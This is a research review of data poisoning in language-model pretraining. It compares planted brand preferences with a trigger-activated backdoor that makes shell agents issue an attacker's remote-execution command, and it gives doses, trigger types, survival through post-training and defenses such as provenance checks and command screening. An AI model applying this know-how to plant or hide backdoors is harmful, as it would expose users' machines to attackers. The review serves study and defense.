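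False matches may become a bigger problem as corpora grow. Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million documents from an already deduplicated corpus. Beyond about 10 million documents, close matches in meaning became much more common than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a corpus of rewritten text, the same change began at about a tenth of that size. The texts stating a planted claim would therefore form one of many groups of similar texts, most of which were not planted.

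In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for programming problems equivalent to those in two public tests, using embeddings to find candidates and a language model to judge them. They then applied the methods that developers use to remove test questions from training data. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents, and a combination of MinHash and matching 13-token sequences removed at most 0.09%. Many of the equivalents shared a solution with the test problems but little wording, so they were harder to match than ordinary paraphrases. But the researchers knew which problems to look for, an advantage that a defender against poisoning lacks.

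Stating a fact in varied ways makes it easier for a model to use, but also makes the copies harder for deduplication to match. Deduplication works best on identical sentences, which are the least useful to a model. Word matching misses paraphrases, and semantic matching may also miss a manual, a news story and a forum reply that support the same claim, because most of their content differs.

Defenders can rely more on where a text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers filter comments separately from the rest of a page, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and compare snapshots of a page to see what outsiders have added. Zhang and colleagues also recommend checking the content itself, for example by verifying factual claims and running code.

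### What the surviving text does to a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that included planted comparisons of rival companies. They used three pairs of rivals, one each in cars, aircraft and vaccines. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions and answers by hand, all favoring the same company but for different reasons, such as safety or cost. They used 40 for training and 20 for testing.

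The test compared the probabilities a model gave to two answers that were identical except for swapped company names. Models trained on clean data favored the attacker's company 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, before and after instruction tuning, which here meant finetuning on clean chat and safety data. The percentages at the top are the poison's share of pretraining tokens.

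| Weights | 0.001%, before | 0.001%, after | 0.1%, before | 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after instruction tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Each pair had only 20 test items, so the remaining differences of one to three points in the largest models could be noise. Hu and colleagues later found the opposite trend with model size.

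The larger models also trained on more text, so the same share of poison gave them more exposures to each item. If each item had about 50 tokens, a share of 0.001% meant roughly 13 exposures per item for the smallest model and 260 for the largest. This could explain why, at that share, the effect before instruction tuning grew with model size. At 0.1%, even the smallest model had about 1,300 exposures to each item, and the effect may already have reached its limit.

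A share of 0.1% is also more than the comment estimate would support. If web pages averaged 1,000 tokens, 50-token comments on 0.13% of them would make up about 0.0065% of the text, and an attacker would have to post on every page with comments to reach that share.

The format of the poison made little difference before instruction tuning. At 0.1%, the largest model's preference rose by 18 to 19 points whether the items looked like chat transcripts, had simple question and answer labels, or had no labels. After instruction tuning, the effect was +2.6 points for the transcripts, +2.2 for the labeled questions and −0.3 for the unlabeled text. Later training may therefore override plainer text more easily, though such text may also be harder to filter out.

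In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, post-training removed little of the effect of inserted documents, but their test used the documents themselves. Graf and colleagues tested new comparisons in a chat format. After instruction tuning, a model could still remember the planted text but no longer favor the company in its answers.

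## October 2026: varied descriptions outperform demonstrations in pretraining

Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences mostly faded from their larger models after clean finetuning. Three months later, Hu and colleagues reported the opposite for a planted action, which survived clean post-training and which larger models performed more often. When they planted the same behavior by description and by demonstration, at the same dose and in the same corpus, the descriptions worked far better.

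### One behavior, planted two ways

Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned each model into an agent that answers requests with shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. The attacker wanted the agent to issue one fixed command whenever a trigger appeared. That command would let the attacker run any program on the user's machine.

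At the full dose, the poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens. Some runs used demonstrations, conversations where a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others used descriptions, ordinary technical documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that ordinary text doesn't contain, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a family of ordinary-looking file paths. These might already exist on the target's computer, in which case the user's own request could set off the backdoor.

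All the post-training data were clean. The models first went through supervised finetuning on about 150,000 examples, including roughly 68,000 on shell commands and programming. They then went through preference training, which makes the better of two responses more likely, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks.

To test the agents, the researchers gave them about 1,000 new prompts per trigger and made 32 attempts at each. They counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one attempt, because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. These are the attack success rates after all post-training, averaged over three runs:

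| Trigger | Weights | Descriptions | Lowest and highest run | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File paths | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.0% |
| File paths | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 0.3% |
| File paths | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% | 0.0% |

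The rates for single attempts were much lower. With descriptions, the largest model issued the command in 50.9% of attempts with the file paths and 1.8% with the rare string. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts.

The test prompts may partly explain the large gap between the two triggers. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running something is a natural response. The rare string appeared in text attached to unrelated tasks, and the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything. The control prompts without triggers were also ordinary shell tasks, so the results don't show how often the models would issue the command for a setup request without one of those file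 paths.

Clean finetuning made the backdoor work more often. Before post-training, the largest models trained on descriptions had an average success rate of 30.2% with the file paths, but individual runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. After supervised finetuning, the average was 92.0%, and the later stages barely changed it. Hu and colleagues attribute the low early rates to the base models not having learned the chat format yet. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore miss the backdoor.

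Ordinary tests of the finished agent wouldn't reveal it either. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of shell tasks and were about as accurate as clean models.

### Model size and smaller doses

With both triggers, descriptions at the full dose worked better in larger models. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison isolates the effect of size better than studies in which larger models train on more data. But scores varied widely between runs. With the rare string, the worst 4-billion-weight run scored below the best 1.7-billion-weight run.

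The trend is less clear at smaller doses. Hu and colleagues ran these experiments only once each and, to save computing power, gave the smaller models smaller corpora. With descriptions and the rare string, the success rates after post-training were:

| Weights | Corpus | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
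| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.0% | not run | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | not run | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With 50,000 documents, the middle model did far better than the largest, and better than any model of its own size at the full dose of about ten times as many documents. The researchers attribute the odd order of the largest model's two results to running each test only once. Chance may also explain the 20.8%, so these runs can't establish how success depends on dose.

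The 1.4% is 14 prompts out of 1,000, or about 0.07% of attempts. The same model never issued the command on those tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real but very weak. With the file paths, 250 documents had no effect in any model, and 2,500 had none in the two smaller models. The researchers did not try 2,500 of these documents in the largest model, where they would have had the best chance of working.

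### A belief or a memorized string?

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which training on clean conversations can easily overwrite. They argue that descriptions instead teach a belief about which action is appropriate in a situation. Post-training teaches the model to use its tools in a new chat format but doesn't correct that belief, so the agent still acts on it in the new format.

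The results fit this account, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the descriptions were also more varied than the demonstrations. Both covered 10,000 topics, but the descriptions came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, giving 500,000 possible combinations against 200,000. The descriptions also took many forms, including manuals, change logs and forum answers, while every demonstration was a conversation.

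Having 2.5 times as many combinations seems unlikely to make the success rate 29 times as high, especially since most of the benefit of rewording in earlier experiments came from the first few versions. Document diversity could matter more, as it did when researchers used synthetic documents to implant beliefs. But Hu and colleagues never varied it on its own, and no run repeated one description or limited the descriptions to a single kind of document.

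The number of exposures may have differed too. Judging from the smaller runs, descriptions averaged about 200 tokens, so the full dose contained roughly 500,000 of them. The paper gives no count for demonstrations. If those conversations were longer, the model would have seen the command fewer times within the same token budget.

The demonstrations used 32 public chat formats, but never the format of the finished agent. This is realistic for an attacker who doesn't know that format, but it leaves open whether demonstrations in the agent's format would have worked as well as descriptions. The reported tests also don't show how the base models responded in the formats used by the poison, so the demonstrations may have taught the behavior before post-training erased it, or they may never have taught it properly.

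An earlier experiment shows that demonstrations can still work when the format changes. For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Their poisoned conversations used five chat formats, none of which matched the one in post-training. After clean supervised finetuning and preference training, models still answered triggered prompts with gibberish, in some cases up to 100% of the time. Models with more than a billion weights also learned to repeat their prompts after a trigger, and they revealed more of the prompt text than clean models did under a handwritten attack.

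A model can produce gibberish or repeat its prompt without recalling a particular string, because almost any jumble of characters counts as gibberish and the prompt is there to copy. The agents, however, had to reproduce an exact address from memory. A broader explanation would be that descriptions are better than demonstrations at linking a trigger to stored content across formats, whether or not the result counts as a belief.

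The fixed command makes it hard to distinguish a belief from recitation. Each description contained the whole response, as did the description of the only 2023 chatbot that GPT-3 imitated perfectly. The agents' success may likewise depend on memorizing the command. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown an attacker could plant commands that adapt to the machine.

The models generalized beyond the triggers they had seen. After supervised finetuning, the largest model trained on descriptions had a success rate of 92.0% on new file paths and 92.2% on paths from the poison. But models trained on demonstrations also did about equally well on old and new paths, so this result doesn't favor the belief explanation.

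### Why the effect grew in one study and faded in another

Graf and colleagues used only 40 questions and answers per pair of companies, repeated throughout pretraining. At the 0.1% dose, their largest model saw each one roughly 26,000 times, assuming an average of 50 tokens per item. The agents saw hundreds of thousands of different descriptions about once each. Models are poor at using facts they have seen in only one wording, which could explain why the effect of the repeated questions and answers faded while the effect of the varied descriptions grew.

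Some of the evidence counts against this. Before instruction tuning, the repeated items raised the largest model's preference by 19 points on questions it had never seen, so it had learned more than the 40 items. The number of repetitions was also a poor predictor of how much of the effect lasted. The smallest model at the 0.1% dose saw each item about 1,300 times and kept about 40% of the effect after instruction tuning, while the largest model at the 0.001% dose saw each about 260 times and kept about 20%.

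Zhang and colleagues also planted a preference for each of 100 comparisons of products or facts, using 40 conversations per comparison. The preferences survived post-training, with no clear trend across model sizes up to 7 billion weights. So a preference taught with only 40 wordings doesn't always fade in larger models. But each conversation may have appeared only about 500 times, assuming the same average length of 50 tokens. Extreme repetition could therefore still have made the preferences in the other study easier to remove.

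The two studies differ in many other ways:

| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behavior | Preferring one real company to another | Issuing a fixed command after a trigger |
| Competing text in the corpus | Ordinary text about the companies | Almost none for the rare string |
| Model size | 65 million to 1.3 billion weights | 0.6 to 4 billion weights |
| Pretraining text | About 40 tokens per weight | 100 billion tokens at every size |
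| Post-training | Chat and safety examples | Shell tasks, chat and safety examples, then preference training and reinforcement learning |
| Test | Which of two supplied answers is more probable | Whether the command appears in any of 32 attempts |

The post-training may matter as much as the repetition. Training an agent on shell tasks teaches it to write commands, which is the form the planted behavior takes. Chat training doesn't teach anything similar to a preference for one company, and may weaken that preference by teaching the model to give balanced answers.

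The results on format also fit poorly with the belief explanation. Graf and colleagues found that items without chat labels kept the most influence in the smallest model, at +9.0 points after instruction tuning, but none in the largest, at −0.3. If plain text generally carried over better to a new chat format, it should have done well in the largest model too. But these unlabeled items were still questions followed by answers, so the results don't show how varied descriptions would have performed.

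### Comparing doses across the studies

The table below counts every exposure during training, including repeats, and gives the number of distinct texts separately. The figures for one person, chatbot or claim leave out the rest of the training data. Several are estimates from average lengths.

| Study and poison or fact | Exposures | Tokens | Distinct texts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, one person's biography | 540 | 39,000 | 5 | Exact answers to questions after finetuning: 96.6% |
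| Berglund and colleagues, one chatbot's description | 300 | Short lines | 300 | Acting as described, average over seven chatbots: 17% |
| Slocum and colleagues, one false claim | 2,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 5 million | 2,000 to 10,000 | Answers begin to favor the claim after finetuning |
| Graf and colleagues, one preference, largest model | 1 million | 52 million | 40 | Change in preferred answer after instruction tuning: +2.6 points |
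| Souly and colleagues, gibberish demonstrations | 250 | 420,000 | 250 | Rise in perplexity before post-training: over 200 |
| Hu and colleagues, demonstrations | Not given | 100 million | Up to 200,000 topic and style combinations | Command in any of 32 attempts: 3.2% or 0.0%, depending on trigger |
| Hu and colleagues, descriptions | 500,000 | 100 million | About 500,000 | Command in any of 32 attempts: 92.7% or 10.5%, depending on trigger |
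| Hu and colleagues, few descriptions, rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | 2,500 | Command in any of 32 attempts: 1.4% |

The results in the last column measure different things, so a higher percentage doesn't always mean a stronger effect. Answering a question about a person is easier than acting on a description, and succeeding in a single attempt is harder than succeeding at least once in 32. Only the two full-dose rows for agents compare descriptions with demonstrations using the same behavior, token budget and test.

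The gibberish demonstrations and the smaller set of descriptions contained similar numbers of tokens, but the demonstrations reliably produced a backdoor, while the descriptions made an agent issue the command on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor before post-training, but that probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because a gibberish backdoor in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues survived post-training at a dose of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. The planted behavior therefore seems to matter more than the number of tokens.

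When Hu and colleagues lowered the dose, they reduced exposures and distinct documents together, so the table can't show the minimum number of wordings for an agent. Finding that minimum would take runs that keep the number of exposures fixed but repeat a smaller set of descriptions.

### The same dose with different clean data

The effect of a given number of poisoned examples can also depend on the rest of the training data. In the number-list experiment that Clarke and colleagues published in November 2026, a model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German when the trigger appeared. When 100,000 clean lists were added to the training data, it answered in German 72% of the time.

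More poisoned data did not make up for the lack of clean data. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the full mixture made no difference, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone produced German in at most 4% of answers.

In another test, the training set always contained 30,000 lists. The rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned and was zero when all of them were. A study that measures poison only as a share of the data could therefore find that reducing the share makes the attack stronger.

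The poison worked only when the clean data contrasted with it. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate back to zero. More clean data could also weaken a small amount of poison. With 500 poisoned examples, two runs with 25,000 clean lists reached rates of 10% and 24%, while two with 200,000 reached 0% and 2%. Clarke and colleagues link this drop to batches containing, on average, less than one poisoned example.

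New poisoned examples had little advantage over repeated ones. One pass over 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones gave an average rate of 84%. Ten passes over 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones gave 72% in one set of runs and 77% in another. These lists weren't descriptions of the behavior, so the result doesn't contradict the benefit of paraphrasing facts.

Clarke and colleagues finetuned small language models and trained an image classifier, but did not test pretraining. A web corpus already contains much technical text without the trigger, which might help a model connect a planted command with the trigger. If so, the doses in the table would depend on the corpus as well as the poison. The effect also has exceptions. A second model, with 4 billion weights, learned the German backdoor from poison alone once it had about 50,000 examples.

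### Checking where data came from and what agents do

Developers could measure the risk in their own models by planting harmless backdoors. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding them to large pretraining runs at several doses, then checking which ones survive post-training. This would test models at commercial scale, far larger than any in these experiments. It would not reveal whether an attacker had planted another backdoor.

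To keep poison out of the corpus, Hu and colleagues recommend paying attention to where each text came from. Developers can favor trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web text. Screening the text itself is harder because the descriptions read like ordinary technical documents, with no chat format to filter on and harmless-looking file paths. If a few thousand poisoned documents can have any effect, a filter would have to catch nearly all the poisoned documents in the corpus.

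Graf and colleagues suggest that website owners can help too, by requiring commenters to log in, limiting how fast anyone can post, and flagging repetitive comments. They found the blogging software WordPress on 85.2% of the pages with comments in their sample, so safer default settings in that one product could protect many sites that allow comments.

Hu and colleagues consider checks on an agent's actions more practical, because developers can't guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before it can do damage. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, allow only approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. A separate classifier can screen each command before it runs.

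Such checks are suited to catching a fixed command that fetches and runs an outside program, because that action is suspicious in itself. They would be less effective against a coding agent that adds subtle security flaws to the software it writes. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned pretraining data could cause that behavior.
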